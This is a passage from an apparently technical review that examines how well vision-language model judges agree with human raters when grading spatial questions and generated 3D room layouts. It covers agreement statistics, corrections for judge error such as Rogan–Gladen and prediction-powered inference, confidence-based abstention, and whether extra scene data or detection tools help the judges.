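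*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower kappa, 0.738, for automatic grading of open-ended answers to spatial questions about photographs. Its 1,400 questions also have agreed answers. People matched those answers only 64.9% of the time when they responded in their own words, compared with 87.6% when they chose from four options. A judge and a person can therefore agree on whether an answer matches the key, even when many people looking at the photograph would give a different answer.

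Claude Sonnet 4.6 had even more help in the study by Sousa and colleagues. It received the true answer and a scene graph, which is a structured list of the objects in the photograph, their attributes and their relations. The model did not have to locate anything itself because people had already done so.

The judge's agreement with people was still modest. On faithfulness, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.488 with an individual annotator's. Sousa and colleagues conclude that the judge operates at the human ceiling, which is true only because that ceiling is low. Two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.443 with each other. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline cases, which tends to lower both correlations.

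The judge and the annotators disagreed partly because the annotators saw the photograph, while the judge was given the scene graph. On 56 of the 198 items, the judge gave a low score for faithfulness and the annotators gave a high one. The reasoning in these cases mentioned fewer spatial relations than the reasoning the judge scored highly. The judge marked it down for skipping relations in the graph, but it seemed reasonable to someone looking at the photograph.

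Supplying the true answer doesn't guarantee high agreement either. The judge and one annotator both had the true answer, but their ratings of whether the final answer was correct had a correlation of 0.655. The correlation between the annotators was 0.673.

High agreement doesn't always depend on an answer key. Qwen3-VL-Plus had no reference answer to compare with when it checked the computer agents. But Li and colleagues wrote checkpoints that described definite states, and human reviewers rejected tasks whose success was a matter of opinion. The record of a run also includes the agent's actions, so the judge may sometimes have been able to tell whether a checkpoint was met without examining the screen closely.

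The judge often needs text from a screen, such as a file name or the contents of a cell, and text is one of the easier things for a VLM to read. Perrault and colleagues tested 26 VLMs and found that the best models did well when the answer was written in the picture, as on a label or a number plate, unless the text was long or unusual. The models did poorly at reading a tape measure, judging whether the tape leaned, and checking whether a small bolt was present. Judging a furnished room is much closer to these tasks than to reading text.

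### One question at a time

A model that judges a whole room has to get many things right at once, so asking it narrower questions should improve its agreement with human raters. Most of the high agreement figures in the table do come from single yes/no decisions, but the results from *MDMR-Bench* show that asking a single question doesn't guarantee high agreement.

Its judges answered one checklist question at a time, and three of the four were strong proprietary models. Their kappas were still only 0.62 to 0.64. The LEGO judges had even lower kappas on single constraints.

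The questions were fairly clear to people. Five annotators answered each one, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88. The published figures imply that one answer, presumably "yes", made up roughly 70% of the total. With that split, an alpha of 0.88 means that two annotators disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro disagreed with the majority of annotators on 15%, so it made errors that people seldom made.

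Those errors also accumulate across the questions about each picture. The human check covered 5,924 questions about 800 pictures, an average of 7.4 per picture. If its errors were independent, Gemini would answer every question correctly for only 31% of the pictures. Zheng and colleagues limit this problem by averaging the answers.

The paper also reports a Spearman correlation of 0.862 for Gemini, much higher than the kappa of 0.642. This correlation probably compares total scores. It can't describe the individual yes/no answers, because Spearman and Pearson correlations are identical when there are only two possible values, and the Pearson correlation was 0.643. As with Yang and Lin's rankings of image retrieval systems, averages can agree with human ratings much better than the individual decisions do.

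### Lopsided labels, small samples and discarded cases

Percentage agreement can be high because most items have the same label, and this explains part of the 85% in *MDMR-Bench*. The agreement of 85.3% and kappa of 0.642 imply a chance agreement of about 59%. If Gemini and the annotators said "yes" equally often, a judge that always said "yes" would have agreed with the annotators about 70% of the time, 15 percentage points less than Gemini did.

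The same correction makes the program used by Perrault and colleagues look less impressive. A majority of the human raters rejected 62 of the 95 photographs and accepted the other 33. The program rejected 58 of those 62 but accepted only 20 of the 33. That is 82% agreement, but a kappa of 0.58.

Imbalanced labels can't explain the highest kappas, though, because kappa already corrects for the chance agreement they produce. GPT-5-mini's figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so that check must have had almost equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

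Small samples are a more serious problem for some studies than for others. With 350 items, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5-mini's kappa runs from about 0.94 to 0.99, so luck is unlikely to explain the high agreement. The kappa of 0.827 for finished computer tasks comes from 100 runs. The best agent in *WindowsWorld* completed only about a fifth of its tasks. If the same share of those 100 runs succeeded, the judge and the annotators disagreed on five or six of them, and three more disagreements would have reduced kappa to about 0.73.

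Researchers also tend to remove difficult cases before they measure agreement. Li and colleagues rejected tasks with ambiguous instructions, and Zheng and colleagues filtered out ambiguous cases. Perrault and colleagues left photographs out of their comparison if the raters were tied. They also stopped asking whether photographs of number plates were acceptable, because raters disagreed about small but legible plates.

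Leaving out questions that people can't settle is sensible when the aim is to build a fair test, since there is little point in marking a model wrong on them. But it means that the published agreement describes clear cases, and a judge in use also has to handle unclear ones. For example, *REALITYBENCH* includes an instruction to photograph car damage from "about an arm's length" and treats distances between 1.5 and 3 metres as too uncertain to score. "Next to the desk" is similarly hard to judge in a furnished room.

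### Newer judges and one sentence at a time

In the table, GPT-5-mini has a much higher kappa than GPT-5.4 because its task was easier. It is the older and smaller model, so the judge's age doesn't explain the order of the results. The model matters more when the task stays the same. On the *MDMR-Bench* questions, Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.17 higher than Qwen3-VL-32B's.

The best evidence that recent models have improved comes from Zhang's study of November 2026, because its judges had to look at an image and had no answer key. Zhang was investigating why VLMs often do worse on spatial questions when they write out their reasoning first, and needed to know whether the sentences in that reasoning were true.

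Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra each received an image of two overlapping shapes and a sentence about it, for example that a hexagon was on top. They judged the sentence "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". They agreed on 96.1% of the sentences for which both gave a definite answer (kappa = 0.92).

That kappa measures agreement between two models, not agreement with people. In *SpatialChain*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's faithfulness scores had a correlation of 0.74 with those of a second judge, GPT-5.6, but 0.49 with those of an individual annotator. The human check contained more borderline cases, which accounts for some of this gap. But the two models also worked from the same scene graph, so they could agree with each other for reasons unrelated to the photograph.

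Zhang checked the judges against a human rater only on a small scale. Zhang was the sole rater and labelled 30 sentences without knowing the judges' answers. On the 24 sentences with a clear label from both Zhang and the judges, Zhang agreed with the two judges' shared verdict 23 times (96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99%). If the six excluded sentences all counted as disagreements, the rate would fall to 77%.

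The task was also easy. Each image contained only two main shapes, and the sentence named both, so the judges hardly had to search. In 98.6% of the images in this set, the shape in front also had the larger visible area, so a judge could be right nearly every time by choosing the larger shape, without working out which one covered the other.

The judges probably didn't need that shortcut. In another test, the front shape was never the larger one as drawn. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 99.1% of those questions correctly and GPT-6-Astra answered all of them correctly. Then Zhang made the pictures harder, with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur, smaller shapes and other shapes as distractions. These were the results, with kappa measured against the true arrangement:

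| Model | Correct on the harder pictures | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 96.7% | 0.93 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.3% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| HY4 | 67.9% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.1% | 0.20 |

(The kappas follow from the percentages, because the test contains equal numbers of each arrangement.)

The best recent models can judge one clear spatial relation very accurately, but their accuracy still drops, and varies widely between models, when the task is visually harder. The 2025 judges' failures on LEGO are therefore out of date as a guide to how well the best models judge a simple relation, but not yet as a guide to how well they judge whole rooms.

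A rough calculation suggests that newer models would do much better than the older judges but still reject many perfect scenes. On spatial questions about ordinary photographs, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 93.0% of the time and GPT-6-Astra 88.1%. If they checked LEGO's constraints with the same accuracy and made independent errors, then with 9.6 constraints per description, Claude would pass about half of the perfect scenes and GPT-6-Astra about 30%. The older judges passed roughly 5%. The real pass rates for the newer models could be lower, because LEGO's rooms contain small and partly hidden objects, or higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same scenes.

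### Justifications that override the image

Many judges write a justification before giving a verdict. Zhang's main experiment suggests that this can be risky, because open models with up to 38 billion parameters tended to base their answers on the sentence they had just written, even when the image contradicted it.

Zhang tested seven open models on questions about left and right in 151 photographs. Mirroring a photograph reverses the correct answer. When the models answered directly, mirroring reduced the share of answers that were correct for the original photograph by 70 percentage points on average, so the answers mostly followed the image. Zhang then kept each model's written reasoning about the original photograph, removed its conclusion, and swapped in the mirrored photograph. This time the share fell by only 3 points, because the models were repeating what they had written.

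Some of the newest models did better. In a similar test with the harder pictures of shapes, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon usually followed the new image rather than their earlier text. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 almost always followed the text, but Zhang had turned off reasoning for those three, so the difference may come from that setting rather than the models.

Claude noticed when the image changed after it had written a true sentence, but on the 17 pictures where its original sentence was false, even Claude usually didn't correct the mistake while the original image was still there. A judge is more often in this second situation, because the image doesn't change between its justification and its verdict. A justification that begins by misplacing the chair may therefore lead to a confident wrong verdict, at least in open models.

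### Whose labels count?

All of these figures use people's verdicts as the standard, but the result can depend on who the raters are. In *REALITYBENCH*, four of the six raters were authors of the paper. Most raters agreed with the majority of the others on 76% to 92% of photographs, though one author, who rated only 18, agreed on 67%.

Perrault and colleagues tuned their program to these raters' verdicts, then used it as the standard for VLMs. The best models had an F1 score of 0.61, about the same as the 0.59 scored by one person who was not an author. This doesn't show that the models were good judges, since the person may have scored low only because they understood the written requirements differently from the authors.

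Similar scores can also hide different kinds of mistake. In the three types of scene where the researchers could trace the errors, models applied the requirements consistently to what they reported seeing, but they often misreported the scene. For instance, they described 75% of upright tape measures as tilted. Such misreadings caused most of their wrong rejections. A different set of raters might settle what "an arm's length" means, but an upright tape measure described as tilted would still be an error.

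Sometimes groups of raters disagree with each other. *Jury Duty*, a study of raters in the United States and China, found that raters within each group were consistent but the two groups diverged. Six judge models leaned towards one of the two groups. A developer who validated such a judge only with the group it favoured would get a high agreement figure, but the same judge would score lower with the other group. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, so it is better to report agreement with each group separately.

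But differences of taste or culture don't fully explain the gap between judges and people. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues published in December 2025, tests judges on pairs of outputs for which human experts had a strong shared preference. It covers image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. People chose the preferred output more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so 75% to 80% of the time, depending on the task, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% to 75%, and GPT-4o about 59%. Judges clearly improved from one generation to the next, but even the best one missed some preferences on which people largely agree. Models released since then may have narrowed the gap.

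## What does weak agreement do to benchmark results, and can it be corrected?

Benchmarks usually publish pass rates rather than verdicts on individual scenes. A judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over many scenes, but its tendency to reject good scenes or accept bad ones does not.

### The pass rate a judge reports

Suppose people would pass 40 of the 100 rooms that a program builds. The judge passes some of those 40, in proportion to its sensitivity. It also passes some of the other 60 by mistake, in proportion to 1 minus its specificity. In general:

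reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When two programs are compared, the term 1 − specificity is the same for both and cancels:

reported gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The factor on the right is Youden's J. On a balanced test set such as LEGO's, it equals Cohen's kappa. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same result in *Balanced Accuracy* and describe the judge as a filter that scales down true differences.

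The table applies the formula to two programs with true pass rates of 40% and 60%. The last column gives the number of scenes per program needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Judge | Reported for the 40% program | Reported for the 60% program | Gap in points | Scenes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 | 94 |
| Sensitivity 0.05, specificity 1.00 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | about 3,800 |
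| Sensitivity and specificity 0.82 | 43.6% | 56.4% | 12.8 | about 240 |
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.525 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 1.0 | about 39,000 |

The judge in the second row resembles Gemini 2.5 Pro on LEGO, as reconstructed from its published scores. It needs about 40 times as many scenes as a perfect judge, far more than LEGO's 130 descriptions provide. The judge in the third row is close to GPT-4.1 when it could look up the scene's data, and needs about 2.5 times as many scenes as a perfect judge.

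The last row has the same J as the second but needs ten times as many scenes, because a pass rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 2%. J alone therefore doesn't determine how useful a judge is. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges exactly as J does. In 75.2% of their 100,000 simulated scenarios, this method picked the judge that ranked models best, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

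But one of their own examples shows that the rule can favor a judge that needs more samples. They prefer a judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975 (J = 0.225) to one with 0.20 and 1.00 (J = 0.20). The second judge would need about 30% fewer samples to tell apart two systems with true rates of 20% and 15%, because it makes no false detections.

False passes matter more when good scenes are rare, as they are in practice. Kang and colleagues had three undergraduates check 20 scenes from each of five room-building programs. By majority vote, only 7 of the 100 scenes met every constraint. On LEGO, GPT-4.1 passed 9 of 130 good scenes and 2 of 130 bad ones. At those estimated error rates, a program with a true pass rate of 10% would get a reported rate of about 2%, and two-thirds of its passes would be false.

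### When errors differ between systems

So far the judge has had the same error rates for both programs, so it shrinks the gap but keeps the order. If its error rates differ between programs, it can reverse the order.

Suppose program A has a true pass rate of 60% and program B 40%. The judge has a specificity of 0.90 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for B and only 0.60 for A, perhaps because A's rooms contain smaller objects that the judge often misses. The judge would then pass 40% of A's scenes and 42% of B's, which reverses their order, and grading more scenes would only make the wrong order look more certain.

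A similar problem occurs with text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large, grade answers to exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma 4 had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In mathematics, where the judges performed better, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's verdicts put them 4.6 points apart and reversed their order.

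A judge can even reverse a ranking completely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes/no questions when the judge grades by its own answers and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. If the judge answers 70% of the questions correctly, a model that answers 80% correctly agrees with it on those 70% and on the 20% that both get wrong, so the model scores 90%. A perfect model scores only 70%, because the judge marks it wrong on every question that the judge gets wrong.

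High average agreement doesn't rule out such problems. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of each model's outputs, it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only when their scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). At 90% agreement, that is 20 percentage points. This is a worst case, and real judges often do better, but in many published comparisons the models differ by only a few points.

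### Opposite rankings of the same rooms

In the clearest example with furnished rooms, Sengupta and colleagues scored the same layouts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with their rule-based evaluator. Higher scores are better on every measure, including overlap.

| Program and model | Average, VLM | Average, rules | Orientation, VLM | Orientation, rules | Overlap, VLM | Overlap, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
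| LayoutGPT, Gemini | 59.9 | 63.2 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| Holodeck, Gemini | 59.7 | 72.2 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 80.9 | 97.2 |
| Holodeck, Qwen | 59.5 | 75.1 | 60.6 | 52.8 | 75.2 | 96.0 |
| LayoutGPT, Qwen | 59.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 16.8 | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| LayoutVLM, Qwen | 55.8 | 80.3 | 45.5 | 59.4 | 71.1 | 92.3 |
| LayoutVLM, Gemini | 55.3 | 80.0 | 50.1 | 58.7 | 64.7 | 91.5 |

The two LayoutVLM systems come last under the VLM judge and first under the rules. Of the 15 possible pairs of systems, the two evaluators put 11 in opposite order. (The paper's text names Holodeck with Qwen as the judge's top system, but its table puts LayoutGPT with Gemini first.)

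Most of the reversal comes from orientation and overlap. The judge also placed both LayoutVLM systems in the top three for whether the objects make sense together. But it gave them the two lowest scores for orientation, where the rules gave them the two highest.

The view from above may explain part of this, since LayoutVLM's two systems ranked second and fourth when the judge saw the rooms from the left.

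The table shows that researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same rooms by changing the evaluator. It doesn't establish that LayoutVLM is best, because the rules were checked against people on only 36 comparisons, and the students in *Global-Local Monte Carlo Tree Search in Vision-Language Models* preferred Holodeck's rooms.

### Inverting the formula

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, solving the pass-rate formula for the true rate removes the bias:

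true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. For the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.82, the estimator corrects a reported rate of 43.6% to (0.436 + 0.82 − 1) / 0.64 = 40%, the true rate.

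In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates from scenes that people have labelled. With 130 good and 130 bad scenes, uncertainty in those estimates would leave a margin of about 7 points on either side of that 40%, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of new scenes.

For a judge as strict as Gemini, the correction is nearly useless. Gemini's estimated sensitivity rests on 6 passes among 130 good scenes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 10%. Even if the specificity were exactly 1, a reported rate of 2% could mean a true rate anywhere from 21% to 94%. If Gemini wrongly passed 2% of bad scenes, which the 130 bad scenes tested are too few to rule out, the true rate could be zero.

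The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. Fiedler notes that the corrected estimate can then be further from the truth than the raw one. Measuring the error rates on one system and reusing them for others saves labelling but can leave systems in the wrong order. In the example of programs A and B, applying B's error rates to both gives 37.5% for A and 40% for B, when A's own error rates would recover its 60%.

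Fiedler simulated such reuse with a true gap of 5 points between two models and a J of 0.3 for one of them. When J was 0.6 for the other, the corrected estimate of the gap was less accurate than the uncorrected one. In the biology data, reuse also produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each system before sharing error rates, which requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

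*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimation and lets them vary between groups of outputs. This should help if developers can identify groups where those rates differ, such as rooms with many small objects.

Another kind of correction adjusts for a judge's known preference, such as for long answers. This can make the results worse if the preference partly reflects quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that in a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with human quality scores, so removing the effect of length made it harder to find the best summaries. Correcting a judge's room scores by marking down crowded rooms would carry the same risk if people prefer rooms with more furniture.

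### Using a small human sample directly

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. The judge grades a large number of scenes, people grade a small random sample of scenes from the same system, and the difference between people and the judge on that sample corrects the judge's overall rate:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all scenes + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

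Suppose the judge passes 44% of 2,000 scenes. In a random sample of 200 of them, it passes 90 and people pass 82, so its pass rate is 4 points too high and the corrected estimate is 40%. This estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, provided the human labels are right and the sample is random.

A bad judge can still add noise. The refined version, PPI++, therefore weights the judge's verdicts by how closely they correlate with the human labels. If they don't correlate at all, the weight is zero and the estimate is the human pass rate on the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable at low J, where Rogan–Gladen failed. But it requires a separate human-labelled sample for every system.

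### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels any such correction can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's pass/fail verdicts and the true ones. Using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a fraction ρ², however many scenes it grades. This limit holds for any unbiased estimate that uses randomly sampled labels and treats the judge as a black box.

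For a program with a true pass rate of 40%, the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.82 could save about 40% of the labels. The strict judge, with a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 1.00, could save about 3%.

The proof also gives a limit for evaluating new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

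If a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, a judge that passes every output agrees with the truth 90% of the time and saves no labels. A judge that fails all 10 bad outputs but also fails 10 good ones agrees just as often, and it could save about 44% of the labels. To save more than half, a judge would have to agree more than 90% of the time.

Room-building programs rarely succeed, but the same limit applies to them, because swapping the labels "pass" and "fail" changes neither the agreement nor the correlation. If a program succeeds 10% of the time, a judge that marks every attempt as a failure is right 90% of the time, and any judge must beat that to save more than half of the labels. Beating it isn't enough, though, since the strict judge would agree 90.5% of the time on such a program and save less than 5% of the labels.

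In tests on text benchmarks, savings exceeded one half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. The one-half limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. For example, Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the human sample could shrink to a quarter. Checking whether a room contains two chairs may well be easier than building the room, so a good judge of scenes could save more than half, although the plain judges in LEGO were not good enough for that.

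### Acting only on confident verdicts

Another approach is to use only the judge's high-confidence verdicts and leave the rest to people. This works only if those verdicts are more likely to be correct than the others.

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) examined three judges on 5,717 answers from Chen and colleagues' benchmark, using the probability each judge gave to each score from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on a single score for 83% of the answers, yet it matched the human score only 32% of the time. LLaVA-Critic-7B and Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B also matched it about a third of the time. All three scored bad answers too high. Answers that people scored 1 got an average of 1.9 from Gemini, 2.7 from LLaVA-Critic and 3.0 from Phi-4.

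Kumar and colleagues then used conformal prediction to turn each judge's single scores into ranges that contain the human score 90% of the time. The method uses part of the human scores to estimate how far each judge's scores typically are from the human ones. The ranges averaged about 3 points wide, on a scale whose ends are only 4 points apart. For LLaVA-Critic, they varied from 2.1 points for questions about a picture's aesthetics to 3.5 for infographics.

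The paper's title overstates how well the judges rank, since their correlations with the human scores were only 0.30 to 0.46. The weak agreement may be partly due to the human scores, because each came from one annotator. On a set of image captions with scores averaged over at least three annotators, LLaVA-Critic's ranges shrank to 0.7 points and its scores matched people's 81% of the time. But captions may be easier to grade, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better labels.

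Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, used the same data to study how an auditor could check a vendor's claim that some confidence rule lets a judge keep at least 60% of its verdicts with few serious errors. A serious error is a score more than one point from the human score. Showing that one rule fails doesn't refute the claim, because the vendor can switch to another.

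The six rules tested combined three measures of confidence with two thresholds for each. For every judge and every split of the data, none of the six rules met a certain range of error targets, even though the data still looked like a mix of populations in which some rule would have worked for each. This range was typically 5 to 6 percentage points wide for the three judges. In 28 of 30 trials, a target from the middle of the range on one part of the data also fell within the range on a fresh part. With the cleaner caption scores, the range narrowed to 0.3 points, and the target fell within it on fresh data in only 3 of 10 trials.

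These results concern how hard it is to refute a vendor's claim, not how many errors a confidence rule removes. The paper proves that the number of human labels an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to

K × (1 − κ) / (κ × γ²),

where K is the number of separate confidence ranges a rule may combine, κ is here the share of verdicts it must keep (not Cohen's kappa), and γ is the margin by which every rule misses the target. Requiring the vendor to keep 90% of verdicts rather than 60% cuts this quantity to a sixth, because it leaves less freedom to discard inconvenient cases. A developer can avoid most of the cost by fixing a single rule in advance and testing it on fresh labels.

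Even a valid confidence rule can distort a benchmark. Dorner and colleagues point out that if a judge abstains more often on some models' outputs than on others', the remaining verdicts are no longer a fair sample. For instance, if a judge is confident only about sparsely furnished rooms, the pass rate would cover only those rooms.

Developers could collect training scenes by trusting a strict judge's passes and ignoring its fails, but this would take many attempts and could still let in many bad scenes. If Gemini passes 6 in 130 good rooms, and a program generates a good room in 10% of attempts, collecting 100 good rooms would take about 22,000 attempts. If Gemini also passed 1% of the bad rooms, the collection would also include nearly 200 bad rooms.

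Kang and colleagues tried selecting training scenes with their own evaluator, LEGO-Eval, which looks up scene data and checks one constraint at a time. They trained a simulated robot to pick up objects in response to instructions such as "pick up the apple that is closer to the bowl". The robot succeeded 4% of the time after training on 100 scenes that contradicted their instructions, 9% after training on an even mix of correct and contradictory scenes, and 10% after training on 100 scenes that LEGO-Eval had passed. The contradictory scenes clearly did harm, but with 100 test scenes, the difference between 9% and 10% is too small to show that the selection helped.

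### Judges as critics

The program that built a room can also use a judge's comments to fix faults in it. Kang and colleagues did this with rooms from Holodeck over three rounds. Reports from LEGO-Eval improved the rooms more than comments from GPT-4.1 working as a plain judge. They attribute the difference to grounding, since a comment about the wrong object is little help. For example, if a flashlight is missing, a comment that it faces the wrong way doesn't show that the program needs to add one.

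Sengupta and colleagues compared three kinds of critic that commented on a layout while a model revised it. The first applied simple rules, checking whether everything was inside the room, whether all the objects were present, and whether any overlapped. The second was a language model that read the layout as text, and the third was a VLM that looked at rendered images. The researchers then scored the results with their rule-based evaluator.

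| Model | Average, simple rules | Average, text | Average, images | Orientation, simple rules | Orientation, images | Overlap, simple rules | Overlap, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.0 | 74.4 | 77.1 | 43.7 | 55.8 | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.5 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| Holo1.5-72B | 69.0 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 90.0 | 85.1 |
| VL-Reasoner-72B | 68.8 | 70.4 | 67.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 95.4 | 87.2 |
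| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 | 49.1 | 91.7 | 87.1 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that image feedback was the most effective for object choice and orientation. It gave the best average score of the three kinds of feedback for Gemini and UI-Venus, but a worse one than the simple rules for the other three models. Image feedback gave better orientation scores than the simple rules for all five models, but the rules never checked orientation. They did check overlap, and gave better overlap scores for all five, so critics were most useful for the faults they checked for.

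The choice of model also mattered at least as much as the choice of critic. DeepSeek-3.2V, given the layout as text, scored 80.8 with the simple rules, higher than Gemini scored with images. Adding the text layout to Gemini's images lowered its average from 77.1 to 73.7.

A VLM could help here even though Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked finished rooms very badly in the same paper, because a critic only has to point out enough real faults, while a grader has to get the overall verdict right. On LEGO, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to reject half of the satisfied constraints and 90% of the broken ones. At those rates, a judge would make on average 3 false complaints and 3.6 correct ones about a room that meets six of its ten constraints, which is about what Holodeck achieves. The judge would fail almost any room if used as a grader, but more than half of its complaints would identify real faults.

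The two studies also had different requirements. LEGO's descriptions require particular objects in particular places, so a critic has to find those objects first. Sengupta and colleagues' critics could help with faults that are visible at a glance, such as a chair facing away from its table.

A poor judge's comments should become less useful as the room improves. In a room that meets nine of its ten constraints, the same judge would average 4.5 false complaints and 0.9 correct ones, so only about one in six would be right. Acting on them could undo work that was already correct. The program also can't use such a judge to decide when to stop, because the judge would still reject most rooms after every fault had been fixed.

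## Does it help to give the judge more information or tools?

A judge that fails a room because it can't find the chair might do better if told where the chair is. Kang and colleagues tried several versions of this with GPT-4.1 on LEGO. Most left its agreement with people unchanged or increased its errors. The one that worked made the judge look up information for one constraint at a time.

### Handing over the whole scene

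A program that builds a room also stores it as a scene graph, a text listing of every object, wall, door and window, with details such as positions and rotations. An average LEGO scene has about 35 objects, 18 receptacles and 31 walls, doors and windows. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the full graph, with and without the usual four images.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Scene kappa | Constraint kappa |
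|---|---|---|
| Four images | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Scene graph | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Scene graph and four images | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Tools for looking things up (LEGO-Eval) | 0.63 | 0.66 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with people about equally well whether it was given only images or only text, and giving it both did not improve agreement. Having both should have let it correct some mistakes if the image-only and text-only versions made different ones.

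In robotics research, Ray, Arkin and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a long scene graph is hard for a language model to use in *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs*. The model may have to connect facts that are far apart in the text, such as an object and the region that contains it, and it may have to calculate, for instance to find which bag is closest to the robot. They stored the graph in a database instead and let the model write queries, so the database did the searching and arithmetic. This used fewer tokens than pasting in the whole graph and succeeded more often, both at following instructions and at answering questions about a scene. Their largest graph would have taken about 17 million tokens, far more than a LEGO room would, but they found an advantage on a small indoor graph too.

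The scene graph also leaves out details such as colour. Its record of a table gives the table's position, rotation and shape, and a code for the 3D model, so a judge can't check from the text whether the table is red unless its name includes "red". The judge also had no close-up pictures, which LEGO-Eval can request, although Kang and colleagues describe this experiment as giving "full access to scene information".

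### Detectors that added errors

Kang and colleagues also added three modules meant to help the judge identify objects. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the parts of an image that match a phrase. LASER builds a scene graph from images. Point-LLM is a language model that reads point clouds, which represent surfaces as sets of points in space. They tested the modules on the same 100 description-scene pairs on which the plain judge had made 376 errors.

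| Judge | Identification errors | Spatial errors | Attribute errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 150 | 76 | 150 | 376 |
| With Grounding DINO | 288 | 42 | 121 | 451 |
| With LASER | 233 | 100 | 164 | 497 |
| With Point-LLM | 203 | 72 | 172 | 447 |
| LEGO-Eval | 53 | 20 | 46 | 119 |

If the 100 pairs have about 960 constraints, GPT-4.1 with LASER misjudged about 52% of them, which is no better than tossing a coin.

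With Grounding DINO, spatial errors fell by 45% and attribute errors by 19%, but identification errors nearly doubled. The decreases may not be real improvements, because each wrong verdict gets only one label. If the judge used to find the right chair but misjudge its position, and now picks the wrong chair, a spatial error becomes an identification error. Such relabelling could account for all 63 of the spatial and attribute errors that disappeared, but that would still leave 75 new identification errors.

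Kang and colleagues suggest that the judge can't tell whether the added information is relevant to the constraint it is checking. This is a reasonable explanation for why the true scene graph didn't help, but it doesn't fully explain why the modules did harm. If irrelevant detail were the whole problem, the true graph should have done harm as well, since it describes everything in the scene. Instead, it left GPT-4.1's agreement on constraints about where it was, whereas LASER's graph, which is inferred from images, raised the number of errors by a third. (The comparison is rough, because one experiment used all 260 pairs and the other used 100.)

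A simpler explanation is that the modules were often wrong and the judge relied on them anyway. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) reports that Grounding DINO often draws a box even when the requested object is absent. Half the scenes in LEGO are designed to violate their descriptions, some by leaving an object out. If the module drew a box around a black painting in response to the word "laptop", the judge could mistake the painting for a laptop, which is the kind of identification error that increased. Mumuni and Mumuni worked mostly with medical and agricultural images, where they could remove many false boxes by filtering out unusually large ones. That filter may not suit rooms, where a correct box around a bed or a rug can fill much of the picture.

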